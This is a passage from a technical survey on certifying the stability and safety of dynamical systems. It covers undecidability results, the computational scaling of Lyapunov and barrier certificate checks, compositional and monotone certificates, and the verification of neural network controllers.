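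Shevchenko, Liu and Liu (2026), in *Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable*, extend undecidability to smooth systems with very simple equations. Their theorem covers homogeneous polynomial systems of every odd degree from three upwards, with enough variables. They convert any computer program into a system that is stable exactly when the program halts. They obtained the original result with an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, but the main theorem has a machine-checked proof in Lean.

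Their paper also explains why failure is so hard to interpret. Ahmadi and El Khadir had proved that every stable homogeneous polynomial system has a Lyapunov function of the form

$$V(x)=\frac{p(x)}{\|x\|^{2r}},$$

where $p$ is a homogeneous polynomial of degree $2r+2$. A program can therefore try $r=0,1,2,\dots$ and use Tarski's algorithm to decide whether a suitable $p$ exists for each value. If the system is stable, this search is certain to succeed eventually. If it is unstable, the search runs forever. No computable limit on $r$ can tell the user when to give up, because such a limit would make stability decidable.

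These results rule out a method that works for every system, but they do not show that a particular aircraft or robot is hard to certify. The number of variables in the new theorem is very large, and nobody has calculated it. Stability is decidable for homogeneous polynomial systems with two variables, but whether it is decidable with three is an open question.

### What a failed search tells the user

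A search can end without a certificate in several ways, and they justify different conclusions.

| Result | What the user can conclude |
|---|---|
| A state violates the exact conditions | This candidate is not a certificate |
| The solver answers "δ-sat" or runs out of time | Nothing definite, even about this candidate |
| The search reaches its limit on rounds or time | Nothing definite about the template or the system |
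| An exact method proves that the template contains no certificate | Another template is necessary, but the system may still have the property |
| A trajectory provably reaches the unsafe set | The system is unsafe, and no barrier certificate exists |

Linear systems are an exception to the fourth row. Every asymptotically stable linear system has a quadratic Lyapunov function, so proving that none exists also proves that the system is not asymptotically stable.

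Repeated failures can still be evidence that no certificate exists, depending on how often the method succeeds on similar systems that do have one. If each run on such systems succeeded half the time, ten independent runs would all fail with a probability of about 0.1%. On unfamiliar systems the success rate may be far lower, so a single failure is weak evidence. Cao and colleagues report "search exhaustion" when a run uses up its candidates without a verified certificate, and they distinguish this from the rejection of a candidate.

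It therefore makes sense to search for a disproof as well as a certificate. A trajectory that enters the unsafe set disproves safety, and a second equilibrium or a trajectory that repeats forever disproves global stability. But Shevchenko and colleagues show that no procedure can list all the unstable homogeneous polynomial systems, so no type of finite, checkable disproof can cover every one of them.

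## How does the cost grow with the size of the system?

Most of the examples so far have two or three state variables, but a robot arm can easily have a dozen, and a power grid or a motorway can have thousands. The computation a certificate requires depends on the number of state variables, the size of the certificate network and the complexity of the dynamics. Each can matter a great deal on its own. For example, the bound-propagation timings varied widely between systems even for networks of the same size.

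### Counting cells and matrix entries

Suppose a checker divides the range of each state variable into 100 parts and examines every resulting cell. There are $10^4$ cells with two variables and $10^{12}$ with six. At a million cells per second, the check takes a hundredth of a second with two variables, almost 12 days with six, and about three million years with ten.

Splitting only the cells with a narrow margin saves work. But halving a cell along every axis produces four pieces in two dimensions and 1,024 in ten, so the saving soon disappears if many cells need splitting.

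Sum-of-squares programming has no grid, and its cost grows more slowly. To write a polynomial of degree four as a sum of squares, the program needs a matrix with one row for each product of at most two variables. For $n$ variables, the side of this matrix is

$$1+n+\frac{n(n+1)}{2}=\frac{(n+1)(n+2)}{2},$$

which is 66 for 10 states and 1,326 for 50. The program also has to match every coefficient of the polynomial, of which there are 1,001 for 10 states and 316,251 for 50. Standard solvers typically build a second matrix with one row per coefficient. For 50 states, this matrix would fill about 800 gigabytes if stored in full.

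These figures are for a single polynomial of degree four. If the certificate has degree four and the model's equations are cubic, the Lie derivative has degree six, and the first matrix grows to 286 rows for 10 states and 23,426 for 50. Higher-degree dynamics therefore require more computation even when the number of states stays the same. Sines and exponentials also make checking harder, as Cao and colleagues found when they tested SMT solvers on non-polynomial systems.

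### Why learning scales better than checking

A network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons has 4,417 parameters if the system has two state variables and 7,489 if it has 50. Only the first layer grows, because it alone takes the state as input. Each training step evaluates the network and its gradient on a batch of samples, so the computation per step grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. Training on a 50-variable system can therefore be feasible even when no checker could cover its state space.

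The samples become sparser as the state space grows, so the search depends more on the checker. If the checker times out, CEGIS gets neither a proof nor a counterexample.

Checking isn't always the slower part, as Fossil's eight-variable barrier showed, but that barrier was linear and therefore easy to check.

### How large are the systems in the benchmarks?

Published results contain less evidence about large systems than they seem to. For their benchmark, DynaCertBench, Cao and colleagues collected 233 entries from 15 papers and BarrierBench. They merged duplicates, kept one system from each family, and removed structurally redundant and out-of-scope cases, which left 80 systems. Only seven of the 29 entries with five or more state variables remained (about 24%), compared with 36% of the smaller entries. Three of those seven are polynomial.

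Cao and colleagues therefore added 25 systems, which raised the number with at least five variables to 25 out of 105. A language model working with SMT solvers alone verified 53 of the 80 published systems, but only three of the 11 extended ones and one of the 14 new ones. The new systems also have stronger nonlinear coupling between their variables, so dimension isn't the only cause of the drop.

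### Dividing the system into parts

Many large systems consist of small parts that affect only their neighbours. A *compositional certificate* gives each part its own function and limits how strongly the parts may disturb one another. Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026), in *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, use this approach for groups of robots and lines of vehicles. Each agent $i$ has a Lyapunov function $V_i$ of its own state, which must satisfy

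$$\dot V_i\le\sum_j\lambda_{ij}V_j,$$

where the sum covers the agent and its current neighbours. The numbers $\lambda_{ij}$ with $i\ne j$ cannot be negative, and all eigenvalues of the matrix $\Lambda$ that contains them must have negative real parts.

For two agents, the conditions could be

$$\dot V_1\le-2V_1+V_2,\qquad \dot V_2\le V_1-2V_2.$$

$V_1$ may rise while $V_2$ is large, but adding the two inequalities shows that $V_1+V_2$ falls at a rate at least equal to its value. This proves that both agents converge. In general, the eigenvalue condition guarantees that some weighted sum of the functions falls in this way.

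If the coupling is 3 instead of 1, no weighting gives a falling sum. The agents may still converge, but these two functions can't be used to prove it. A compositional certificate therefore works best when the parts interact weakly, and it can fail to prove stability that depends on strong interaction.

Safety works similarly. Each agent has a barrier function $h_i$, with $h_i\ge0$ on safe states, that must satisfy $\dot h_i\ge\sum_j\mu_{ij}h_j$, again with no negative $\mu_{ij}$ for $i\ne j$. When $h_i$ reaches zero and the other functions are not negative, the right-hand side is not negative, so $h_i$ cannot fall further. The proof requires every $h_i$ to change smoothly over time. This assumption can fail for moving robots, because the input to $h_i$ can jump when a new neighbour comes into range.

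Each condition involves only an agent and its neighbours, so the checker can split one large problem into many small ones. The size of each small problem depends on the number of neighbours, not on the size of the group.

Zhou and colleagues tested how training and verification time grows with the length of a platoon, a line of vehicles that follow a leader. Training and verifying from scratch took an average of 2,223 seconds for three followers and 7,207 for six, and did not finish for 30 or 300. They then proposed training once on three vehicles and copying the controllers and certificates to longer platoons. Their results table lists the same 2,223 seconds for 3, 30 and 300 vehicles, since copying requires no further training or checking.

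The theorem that should justify this copying doesn't cover the step from three vehicles to 300. It requires a map that sends each agent of the new system to a different agent of the old one, so the new system cannot have more agents than the old one. This restriction matters because the eigenvalue condition can fail as a chain grows. Suppose each agent in a chain satisfies

$$\dot V_i\le-1.7\,V_i+V_{i-1}+V_{i+1},$$

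without the missing term at either end. The condition holds for chains of up to four agents and fails for five or more, although every agent obeys the same rule.

Some chains can grow without this problem. If each vehicle's inequality involves only that vehicle and the one ahead, the eigenvalues of $\Lambda$ are its diagonal entries, so their signs don't depend on the length of the chain. But the vehicles in this experiment share their states, and the paper does not give such an argument.

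The result for three vehicles comes from Marabou, a verifier for neural networks, and depends on a bound for the error of a learned model ("What does a certificate prove when the model or the sensing was learned from data?"). The certificates for 30 and 300 vehicles remain unproved. Graph-based control barrier functions, which use a graph neural network to describe each robot's neighbours, are also designed for large groups. Zhou and colleagues say that GCBF+, the best-known recent version, lacks formal verification, so its results are supported by tests rather than proofs.

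### Systems that preserve an order

In some systems, a higher state now never leads to a lower state later. Here "higher" means that no variable is smaller: $x\le y$ if $x_i\le y_i$ for every $i$. A system that moves in steps is *monotone* if

$$x\le y\ \text{ and }\ u\le v\quad\Rightarrow\quad f(x,u)\le f(y,v).$$

The pendulum is not monotone, because gravity reduces the velocity faster at a larger angle. Traffic on a single road is often monotone, since extra cars on one stretch don't reduce the number of cars anywhere else.

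*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) uses a road with 1,000 segments as a test case. The density of cars in each segment starts between 0 and 5, and the road becomes unsafe if any density exceeds 40. A segment with density $q$ can send at most $15(1-e^{-0.07q})$ cars per unit of time and accept at most $15(1-(q/50)^3)$. The flow from one segment to the next is the smaller of what the first can send and what the second can accept. At most 7.5 cars per unit of time enter the first segment.

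A single calculation proves this road safe. Set every density to 10 and the inflow to its maximum. Each segment can then send 7.55 and accept 14.88, so it passes on 7.55. The density of the first segment falls slightly, and all the others stay at 10. Because the system is monotone, lower densities and smaller inflows cannot lead to a higher state. So if every density is at most 10, this remains true forever. The function

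$$B(q)=\max_i q_i-10$$

is a barrier certificate, and the same calculation works for a road of any length. A grid with 100 cells per axis would have $10^{2000}$ cells.

This proof also requires the unsafe set to be *upper closed*, meaning that if a state is unsafe, every higher state is unsafe too. Limits on density, concentration or load have this form. The unsafe set for a pedestrian on the road does not, because a car that has already passed the pedestrian is at a higher position but is safe again.

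### From one corner to a general method

Alavi and colleagues prove that a monotone system with an upper-closed unsafe set is safe for all inputs exactly when it has a monotone barrier certificate, one that never decreases when the state rises. The usual barrier argument shows that a certificate implies safety. To show that safety implies a certificate, they take every state the system can reach, add every state below one of these, and give $B$ a low value on this set and a high value elsewhere. In a safe system, the set contains no unsafe state, because the reachable state above it would also be unsafe. The system cannot leave the set because it is monotone. Like other converse theorems, this one proves that a certificate exists but constructs it from the reachable set, which is unknown.

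The search therefore uses a neural network that is monotone by design and covers the state space with boxes. Every state in a box lies between its lower corner, where all variables are smallest, and its upper corner, where they are largest. Checks at these corners can replace checks at all the states between them. With levels $\gamma\le\delta<\eta$ and a window of $K$ steps, the conditions for a system without inputs are:

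- For every box that covers part of the starting set, $B\le\gamma$ at the first $K$ states from the upper corner.
- For every box that covers part of the unsafe set, $B\ge\eta$ at the lower corner.
- For every box, if $B\le\delta$ at the first $K$ states from the lower corner, then $B\le\delta$ at the next state from the *upper* corner.

If the system has inputs, the checks also use the corners of boxes that cover the possible inputs. For $K=1$, these conditions imply the ordinary barrier conditions for steps. For larger $K$, the proof assumes that $B$ has stayed low for $K$ steps in a row and shows that it stays low for one more.

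The training loss measures violations at the corners. A loss of exactly zero proves the certificate, apart from rounding errors, without an SMT solver. The method needs a simulator that can return the next state for any chosen state and input. It doesn't need the equations, but someone has to know that the system is monotone.

The corner conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Alavi and colleagues illustrate this with a two-segment road that has slightly different flows and an inflow of 8.3. One of their boxes covers all densities up to 40. $B$ is low at its lower corner, the empty road, so for $K=1$ it must also be low at the state that follows the upper corner $(40,40)$. That state is about $(41.7,37.5)$, which is unsafe, so the check fails. The search needed 103,000 boxes with $K=1$ but only four with $K=100$, when it took 0.05 seconds.

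That large number comes from how the method refines its boxes, not from the difficulty of the problem. In the same model, the state $(18,18)$ moves to about $(17.98,18)$, so the set of all densities up to 18 is invariant. The function $\max(q_1,q_2)-18$ is therefore a valid certificate with $K=1$.

### The cases with thousands of states

The table shows the largest tests, with times averaged over ten runs. The population model describes species that help one another grow, and the ribosome model describes ribosomes moving along a strand of RNA.

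| System | States | Window $K$ | Simulator samples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | 1,000 | 50,000 | 151,001 | 542 s |
| Oscillators, all connected | 9,000 | 2 | 9,007 | 396 s |
| Oscillators, power-grid layout | 13,659 | 2 | 13,666 | 787 s |
| Population model | 2,000 | 100 | 2,301 | 62 s |
| Ribosome flow | 500 | 2,500 | 8,001 | 3,712 s |
| Ribosome flow | 1,000 | 5,000 | 16,001 | 14,113 s |

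Every sample count equals $n+3K+1$, where $n$ is the number of states. This agrees with a theorem of Alavi and colleagues that the number of simulator queries grows at most linearly with $n$ under certain conditions. The traffic case does not meet one of these conditions, that the number of boxes does not depend on $n$. A box that contained both a state with only segment 1 congested and a state with only segment 2 congested would have the empty road as its lower corner. $B$ would then have to be high on the empty road, but the empty road is a starting state, where $B$ must be low. The unsafe set therefore needs at least one box per segment. These boxes add little computation, because a check at an unsafe corner evaluates only the certificate, not the dynamics.

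The theorem also assumes that $K$ stays below a fixed limit, and it is about the number of queries rather than the running time. When the number of states in the ribosome model doubled, $K$ doubled too, and the computation took 3.8 times as long.

The case with 13,659 states is a network of oscillators connected like the power-grid test case PEGASE. Each oscillator's phase starts between 0 and $\pi/16$ and must not exceed $\pi/8$. A control input acts on every oscillator, and connected oscillators pull each other's phases together. The system is monotone if the coupling is weak enough for the length of the time step and all phases stay between 0 and $\pi/4$. The simulation enforces this range by clipping the phases.

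This task is much easier than you would expect from its size. If all phases are equal and the control is zero, the phases stay constant. By monotonicity, with zero control, phases that start at or below $\pi/16$ never rise above it, so the system is safe without any control. The largest phase minus $\pi/16$ is a certificate for a network of any size. The experiment shows that the software can handle an input with 13,659 components, but is weak evidence that the software can solve hard control problems of that size.

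The network architecture also suits these tasks. One branch takes the largest state variable as its input, and in every test the system is unsafe when any state variable exceeds a common limit. Two other monotone architectures of about the same size produced no certificate within 12 hours for the population model or the road. All three architectures can represent only monotone functions, so monotonicity alone does not explain the success.

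For controller design, the finite checks also require the controller to be monotone, meaning that its output never falls when the state rises. This excludes ordinary negative feedback, such as the pendulum's $u=-x_2$. It also excludes a controller that lets fewer cars onto a road as the road fills up, which is the natural way to prevent congestion.

Alavi and colleagues compared their method, which assumes monotonicity, with Fossil 2.0 and with a method that samples a dense grid and bounds how fast the functions can change. On the population model with two variables, all three succeeded, in 5.2, 47.5 and 85.9 seconds respectively. With three or more variables, only the monotone method found a certificate. The other two either did not converge within 12 hours or ran out of memory. With 100 variables, the monotone method took 10 seconds and 107 samples. The competing methods don't assume monotonicity,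 so the comparison mainly shows how much that assumption helps. Fossil has solved other problems with three and eight variables, so its failure here doesn't show that it is generally limited to two.

### Can the method handle other systems?

Alavi and colleagues write that studying monotone systems "entails limited loss of generality", because any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one. The embedding replaces each state variable with a lower and an upper bound, which doubles the number of variables. The new system is monotone in a suitable order because a wider starting range never leads to a narrower range later. But Alavi and colleagues don't test the method on any non-monotone system.

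The pendulum shows what can go wrong. In steps of 0.1, the linear model is

$$x_1\mapsto x_1+0.1\,x_2,\qquad x_2\mapsto 0.9\,x_2-0.1\,x_1.$$

Suppose both variables start between $-1$ and 1. The highest possible next velocity combines the highest velocity with the *lowest* angle, because the angle has a negative sign. Let $a$ and $b$ be the upper bounds on angle and velocity. The lower bounds are $-a$ and $-b$ by symmetry, so the embedding gives

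$$a\mapsto a+0.1\,b,\qquad b\mapsto0.9\,b+0.1\,a.$$

After ten steps, $a$ is 2.1, so the embedding cannot prove that the pendulum stays below 2 radians. The model's angle never exceeds 1.33 radians from these starting states. The bounds don't record which angles and velocities occur together, and they eventually grow by about 6% per step while the pendulum comes to rest. Smaller starting boxes delay this growth but cannot stop it, and the corner checks don't work with boxes of zero width.

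Other embeddings can give tighter bounds, for example by treating many steps as one. But someone has to derive them, usually from the system's equations, and the method is meant to work without those equations. So the claim of limited loss holds for the embedding as a mathematical construction but doesn't carry over to the certificates.

A pendulum with two state variables is harder for this method than a road with 1,000 segments. How the variables affect one another is a better guide to feasibility than how many there are.

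## Why is a neural network controller hard to certify?

In a neural network controller, every state variable can affect every control input through all of the neurons, and this added coupling makes checking computationally demanding. The controller is also part of the dynamics, so a checker has to bound the combined effect of the controller, the physics and the certificate rather than analyze the controller alone.

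Write the closed loop as $\dot x=f(x,u(x))$, where the network $u$ is the controller. If the certificate $V$ is a network too, the condition to check is

$$\nabla V(x)\cdot f(x,u(x))<0.$$

The condition to check multiplies the gradient of the certificate network by the motion, which depends on the controller network. Bounding the two factors separately can give a poor bound on their product, even when the bounds on each factor are exact. In the linear pendulum model, for example, the energy changes at the rate $x_2u$, the velocity times the torque. With the damping controller $u=-x_2$, this rate is $-x_2^2$, which is never positive. But if velocities range from $-0.5$ to $0.5$ and a checker bounds the factors separately, each factor can be as high as 0.5, so the upper bound on the rate is 0.25. Separate bounds don't account for the torque always opposing the velocity, which is why damping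 works. The McCormick bounds from the section on checking also give 0.25 here. Splitting the range at zero solves the problem in this example, but a large network in several dimensions can need a very large number of splits.

Errors also build up from layer to layer. If the input $z$ of a ReLU neuron lies between $-w$ and $w$, the lowest straight line above its output is $(z+w)/2$, which is too high by $w/2$ at $z=0$. The range computed for the next layer's input is then too wide, so that layer's lines fit less well. These errors also loosen the bounds on the gradient of $V$, which loosen further because the gradient is a product with one matrix for each layer.

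Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, say these multiplications are why their checks don't scale to more state variables. Discrete-time models avoid some of the multiplications because their condition, $V(f(x,u(x)))<V(x)$, contains no gradient, but it still nests the controller inside the dynamics and the dynamics inside the certificate.

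### Counting the linear pieces

A ReLU network is linear (plus a constant) on each of many pieces of the state space, so a checker could take the pieces one at a time. With two state variables, each neuron in the first layer switches on or off along a straight line. A layer of 64 neurons draws 64 lines, which cut the plane into at most

$$1+64+\binom{64}{2}=2{,}081$$

pieces. With $n$ state variables the sum continues up to $\binom{64}{n}$, and for six variables it comes to 83,278,001. Further layers cut these pieces again.

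Trained networks can have far fewer pieces than this limit, so the number of neurons alone is a poor guide to the number of pieces. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) gives exact counts for several networks. A lunar-lander network trained by reinforcement learning, with eight inputs and two layers of 64 neurons, had only 734 pieces in the region examined, although a single layer of that size could have 5.1 billion. Another reinforcement-learned network, with eight inputs and two layers of 256 neurons, had 6,370,164. Listing those pieces took almost 16 minutes on a 64-core processor, before any certificate was checked.

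Yarbrough and colleagues also prove that checking a ReLU Lyapunov function is co-NP-complete. A violation is easy to confirm once found, but no known method can always rule out violations quickly. This is true even on a single linear piece of the function, because the dynamics alone can make the check hard.

### Near the equilibrium

As explained earlier, numerical checks usually leave out a small region, or hole, around the equilibrium. A neural controller adds a more basic problem, because it may not hold the system at the equilibrium. If the pendulum's controller outputs a torque of 0.01 at rest instead of zero, the linear model settles at an angle of 0.01, and no function can prove that it converges to zero. According to Li and colleagues, two earlier methods had this flaw, including the one that started the field. A simple fix is to subtract the network's output at the equilibrium and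 add the torque that the equilibrium requires.

Even if the controller applies the right torque at the equilibrium, the rate at which $V$ decreases shrinks to zero there, which leaves no margin for error in the check. For the pendulum's $V=x_1^2+x_1x_2+x_2^2$, the guaranteed rate of decrease at distance $r$ from the equilibrium is $r^2/2$. If the checker's bounds are off by $w^2$ on a cell of width $w$, the cell can pass only when $w$ is below about $0.7r$. Cells therefore have to shrink in proportion to their distance from the equilibrium, and the cell that contains it never passes.

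Yarbrough and colleagues simplify the check by using a ReLU network for $V$. The gradient of $V$ is constant on each piece, so the check no longer involves a product of two networks and only the motion needs bounds. Near the equilibrium, $V$ is shaped like a cone and can fall at a rate proportional to the distance $r$ from the equilibrium instead of $r^2$, which leaves more room for error. $V$ has no gradient at an edge between pieces, but the state moves into or along one of the neighbouring pieces, and the inequality for that piece still applies at its edge. Their check excludes a radius of $10^{-6}$ around the equilibrium. They put the excluded radius at about $10^{-4}$ for Fossil 2.0, $10^{-2}$ for LyZNet and 0.1, after rescaling, for the method of Li and colleagues.

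None of these checks proves convergence to the equilibrium itself. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) acknowledge this about their own check in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*. *Hyperlyve* claims asymptotic stability, but strictly its numerical check doesn't prove convergence either. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) does prove it for a levitated iron ball, by combining two proofs. dReal checks the Lyapunov conditions away from the equilibrium, and the eigenvalues of the linear approximation show that states close to the equilibrium converge to it.

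### At the limits of the motor

Real actuators have limits, so a neural controller usually ends with a step that clips its output to a minimum and a maximum. This adds two more kinks, and the bounds are looser on any cell that contains one. Clipping also hinders training because, where the output is at its limit, a small change in the weights doesn't change the torque, so the training signal for the controller vanishes there.

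Systems with weak motors also need more complicated certificates. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) studies an upright pendulum whose motor can supply only a third of the torque that gravity exerts when the rod is horizontal. This motor can hold the pendulum still only within about 19 degrees of upright. If the pendulum starts at rest at 30 degrees, it will fall further whatever the controller does, and has to swing round before it can reach the top. A Lyapunov function that covers this start has to decrease even while the pendulum moves away from upright.

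### Training the controller and the certificate together

Most work on neural controllers uses joint synthesis, so that training can change the controller wherever the certificate fails. Chang, Roohi and Gao (2019) began this line of work in *Neural Lyapunov Control* by training a neural Lyapunov function and a controller together, with dReal supplying the counterexamples. Their controllers were linear, which kept the hardest part of the problem small.

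Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021), in *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, made the controller a neural network as well. They used mixed-integer programming, which requires piecewise-linear functions, so they replaced the dynamics with a third network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* still includes a benchmark of this type, in which a shallow ReLU network replaces the equations of a quadrotor. Wu and colleagues (2023) used the true equations directly, computing guaranteed linear bounds on them in each cell.

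Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2021) gave another early example, this time for safety, in *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*. They trained a controller with five hidden neurons and a barrier with ten for a steered car with two state variables. These networks are tiny compared with those used elsewhere in machine learning.

Yang and colleagues replaced the general-purpose solvers with α,β-CROWN, a verifier that uses bound propagation on graphics cards. During training they searched for counterexamples with gradient methods that take little compute, and they left the full proof until the end. They also relaxed the condition on $V$. Earlier methods required $V$ to fall on a whole box of states but certified only the largest level set inside it, so they imposed the condition on states that the certificate didn't cover. Yang and colleagues require $V$ to fall only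 where it is below a chosen level, and they check separately that the next state stays in the box.

In one of their examples, a point in the plane moves by $x\mapsto0.9x$, and the Lyapunov function is $V=x_1^2+x_2^2$. Every state in the box from $-1$ to 1 in both variables converges to the origin without leaving the box. The older approach certifies only the largest disc inside the box, which covers 79% of its area, while the new one certifies the whole box.

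Researchers used this method to verify neural controllers for a pendulum and a two-dimensional quadrotor (one that moves only in a vertical plane), even though the controllers did not observe the full state.

### Aiming for the true region of attraction

Li and colleagues (2025) use continuous-time models, where the gradient makes checking harder. They train towards a function $W$ from a theorem by Vladimir Zubov. It is 0 at the equilibrium, stays below 1 throughout the region of attraction and rises to 1 at the region's edge. One version is

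$$W(x)=\tanh\left(a\int_0^\infty\|x(t)\|^p\,dt\right),$$

where $x(t)$ is the trajectory from $x$, and $a$ and $p$ are positive constants. If the trajectory never settles, the integral is infinite and $W=1$. To avoid simulating forever, the training follows each trajectory for a short time and uses the network's own estimate for the rest.

The same function guides the choice of samples. One batch comes from inside the current estimate of the region and another from states where $W$ is close to 1. For a cart that balances a pole, the final region filled less than 1% of the training domain, so almost all random samples would have missed it. The domain grows during training to include the farthest states that successful trajectories visit. A second stage then adjusts both networks to remove counterexamples.

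The results depend strongly on the number of state variables:

| System | State variables | What the check established | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six small problems, including two pendulums | 2 | Trajectories enter a small set around the equilibrium and stay there | 3 to 4 s |
| Cart with a pole | 4 | The same | 21 hours |
| Two-dimensional quadrotor | 6 | Trajectories cannot leave one particular level set | 58 hours |
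| Full quadrotor | 12 | No proof, but over a million sampled trajectories converged | – |

On the small problems, dReal needed between two minutes and eleven hours, so the faster checker made a great difference there. The six-variable proof is much weaker because it covers only a thin band of states around the level set. It shows that no trajectory crosses the band outwards, but not that any trajectory reaches the equilibrium.

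For the cart with a pole, the certified region had an average volume of 306, compared with 0.02 for the method of Wu and colleagues. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) reached 0.93, in one run out of five. These older methods use discrete-time models, so the problems are not identical. Li and colleagues also claim regions up to 150,000 times larger than before, but that figure comes from the six-variable quadrotor, where they searched for counterexamples and found none but did not prove that the region was valid.

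They also tested the results of the first stage alone. In every run, all sampled trajectories of the cart and the two-dimensional quadrotor converged, but a gradient search still found states where the certificate failed. A controller can therefore behave well in simulation before anyone has a valid certificate for it. These results aren't enough to tell whether the controller or the certificate was at fault, because the second stage changed both.

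### Certifying a finished controller

If the controller already exists and must not change, the search can only adjust the certificate. *Hyperlyve* addresses this case with a program that trains a ReLU Lyapunov function, lists all the function's linear pieces and checks each one against the true equations, with the controller included. Pieces that fail supply counterexamples for the next round.

Yarbrough and colleagues certified two finished controllers, both with $\tanh$ neurons. The first balances a pendulum and has two layers of six neurons. Training and checking its certificate took 11 seconds. The second controls a two-joint robot arm with four state variables and has four layers of 64 neurons. Its certificate took 53 minutes to train and check, for joint angles and velocities between $-\pi/8$ and $\pi/8$. On the arm, Fossil 2.0 and LyZNet did not finish within an hour, and the method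 of Li and colleagues gave no usable certificate.

The same program certified an epidemic model with ten state variables and no neural controller in 77 seconds. The arm took about 40 times as long, although it has fewer than half as many variables. Its equations are also more complicated, so the controller is not the only cause of the longer time.

Candidates that are almost valid take especially long to check. For an early, poor candidate for the arm, all three checkers in the paper's comparison found a violation within three seconds. For a late candidate with only one bad piece, α,β-CROWN took 53 minutes to find a violation, and another verifier, Vibecheck, found none in an hour. Checking the candidate piece by piece found a violation in 13 seconds. The last rounds of a counterexample-guided search are therefore often the slowest, because few violations remain and the margins are small.

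When $V$ falls everywhere in the box, the certificate alone proves attraction only from level sets of $V$ that fit inside the box. For the arm, that region may be much smaller than the box. *Hyperlyve* describes such a system as stable throughout the box, but the pendulum in the section on properties left a box of this kind and never returned to the equilibrium. One of the paper's own test systems, by Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo, also has trajectories that travel far outside the box before they converge.

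### Controllers from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a controller through trial and error, using rewards, and the training is usually not designed to make a later proof easier. In *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) aim to prove that a docking spacecraft eventually reaches its destination and never breaks a speed limit that depends on its position.

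Checking a neural network controller directly over 100 time steps requires a formula with 100 copies of the network, one for each step. With a reach-while-avoid certificate $V$, the checker needs to consider only one step. It compares $V$ at the current state with $V$ at the next one, which takes one copy of the controller and two of the certificate.

Mandal and colleagues still found such certificates hard to train for demanding tasks, so they made two changes. The first, which they call filtering, fixes the certificate's value in advance on the goal and on the unsafe set. The condition on unsafe states then holds automatically, and the network has to learn values only for the remaining states. The second splits a large task into a sequence of certificates, which they train separately and then verify together. With these changes, they obtained verified certificates for a range of properties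 of the spacecraft.

Another stated aim is to keep both the controller and the certificate small so that verification remains practical. The need to verify the controller therefore limits its design, even though it is trained here with ordinary reinforcement learning.

### Does co-training certify only easy controllers?

One objection to joint training is that it selects for controllers that are easy to certify. A proof for such a controller is then weak evidence about neural controllers in general, and the controller may perform worse than one trained without a certificate.

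The training methods give some support to this. Ledesma Martin and Pauli report that training a controller and its certificate together from random weights often fails. They first train the network to imitate a standard linear controller, which engineers could already analyse, then fit a certificate to it, and only then train both together. Zhao and colleagues found that their jointly trained controllers usually respected the safety limits but could perform poorly in other ways, such as stability. They proposed several remedies, including an extra term in the training loss. The finished controller for the robot arm is not a clear exception, because it came from a method that trains controllers with a contraction metric, a related kind of certificate.

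Choosing a controller that can be certified is often good engineering. If a certifiable controller does the job, an engineer who is free to choose has no reason to prefer one that nobody can analyse. Once the checker has accepted the certificate, the guarantee is equally strong however the controller was produced. If training can't find a certifiable controller, that may be a sign that the design has little margin.

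This reply is convincing when someone builds a controller for a known task and can measure how much performance it loses by being made certifiable. Most of these papers compare methods by the size of the certified region, which doesn't measure energy use, speed or comfort, so it doesn't show how much performance is lost to co-training. The reply is much weaker when people want to use a particular network for abilities it gained from other training. Changing that network until a proof succeeds may remove those abilities, and certifying a small replacement is no evidence about the original.

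### What happens to the proof after retraining?

Retraining the controller changes the closed loop, so the old proof no longer applies as it stands. But the old certificate may still be valid if the new controller behaves enough like the old one.

In the linear pendulum model with damping, suppose retraining changes the torque by $e(x)$. For the Lyapunov function used above,

$$\dot V=-V+(x_1+2x_2)\,e(x).$$

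At distance $r$ from rest, $V$ is at least $r^2/2$, and $|x_1+2x_2|$ is at most $\sqrt5\,r$. If the torque changes by at most $Lr$, then

$$\dot V\le-\left(\tfrac12-\sqrt5\,L\right)r^2,$$

which is negative away from rest as long as $L$ is below about 0.22. So the certificate survives if the new controller still gives zero torque at rest and differs from the old one by less than 22% of the distance from rest. The pendulum's barrier tolerates larger changes, because it has a margin on its whole boundary.

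To use such a margin, an engineer has to prove that the two networks' outputs differ by no more than the allowed amount at every relevant state. Test runs can't prove this, and neither can showing that the weights changed only slightly, because later layers can amplify a small change. This proof can still be easier than the original one because it doesn't involve the dynamics or the gradient of a certificate.

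If the margin is too small, the next step is to check the old certificate again with the new controller. For the robot arm, checking the final certificate took 143 seconds, while the whole search had taken 53 minutes. A recheck could therefore be much faster than a new search, although Yarbrough and colleagues did not test this on retrained controllers. If the old certificate fails, it may still be a good starting point. Ledesma Martin and Pauli's joint training method already works like this, with the verifier checking each pair of networks again after retraining.

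A controller that keeps learning while it operates would need a new check before each update takes effect. The alternative is to leave the controller unverified and put a fixed safety filter between it and the machine.

### Controllers with memory

All these certificates require the current state to determine what happens next. If the controller has memory, that memory has to be part of the state.

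Suppose the pendulum's sensor measures the angle but not the velocity. A digital controller can estimate the velocity from the current angle and the previous one, but it has to store the previous angle. Two pendulums with the same angle and velocity can then receive different torques because their controllers have stored different previous angles. The closed loop so has three state variables instead of two, and the certificate has to be a function of all three. The starting set also has to specify which values the stored angle may have when the controller is switched on.

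Yang and colleagues handle this case with an *observer*, a neural network that keeps a running estimate of the full state and corrects it with each measurement. They add the estimation error to the state, so the pendulum has four variables: angle, velocity and the error in each. The observer is built so that an error of zero stays zero. The proof must show that the real state and the error both converge, even though a wrong estimate leads to a wrong torque. Their guarantee covers uncertainty about the starting state but not ongoing sensor noise.

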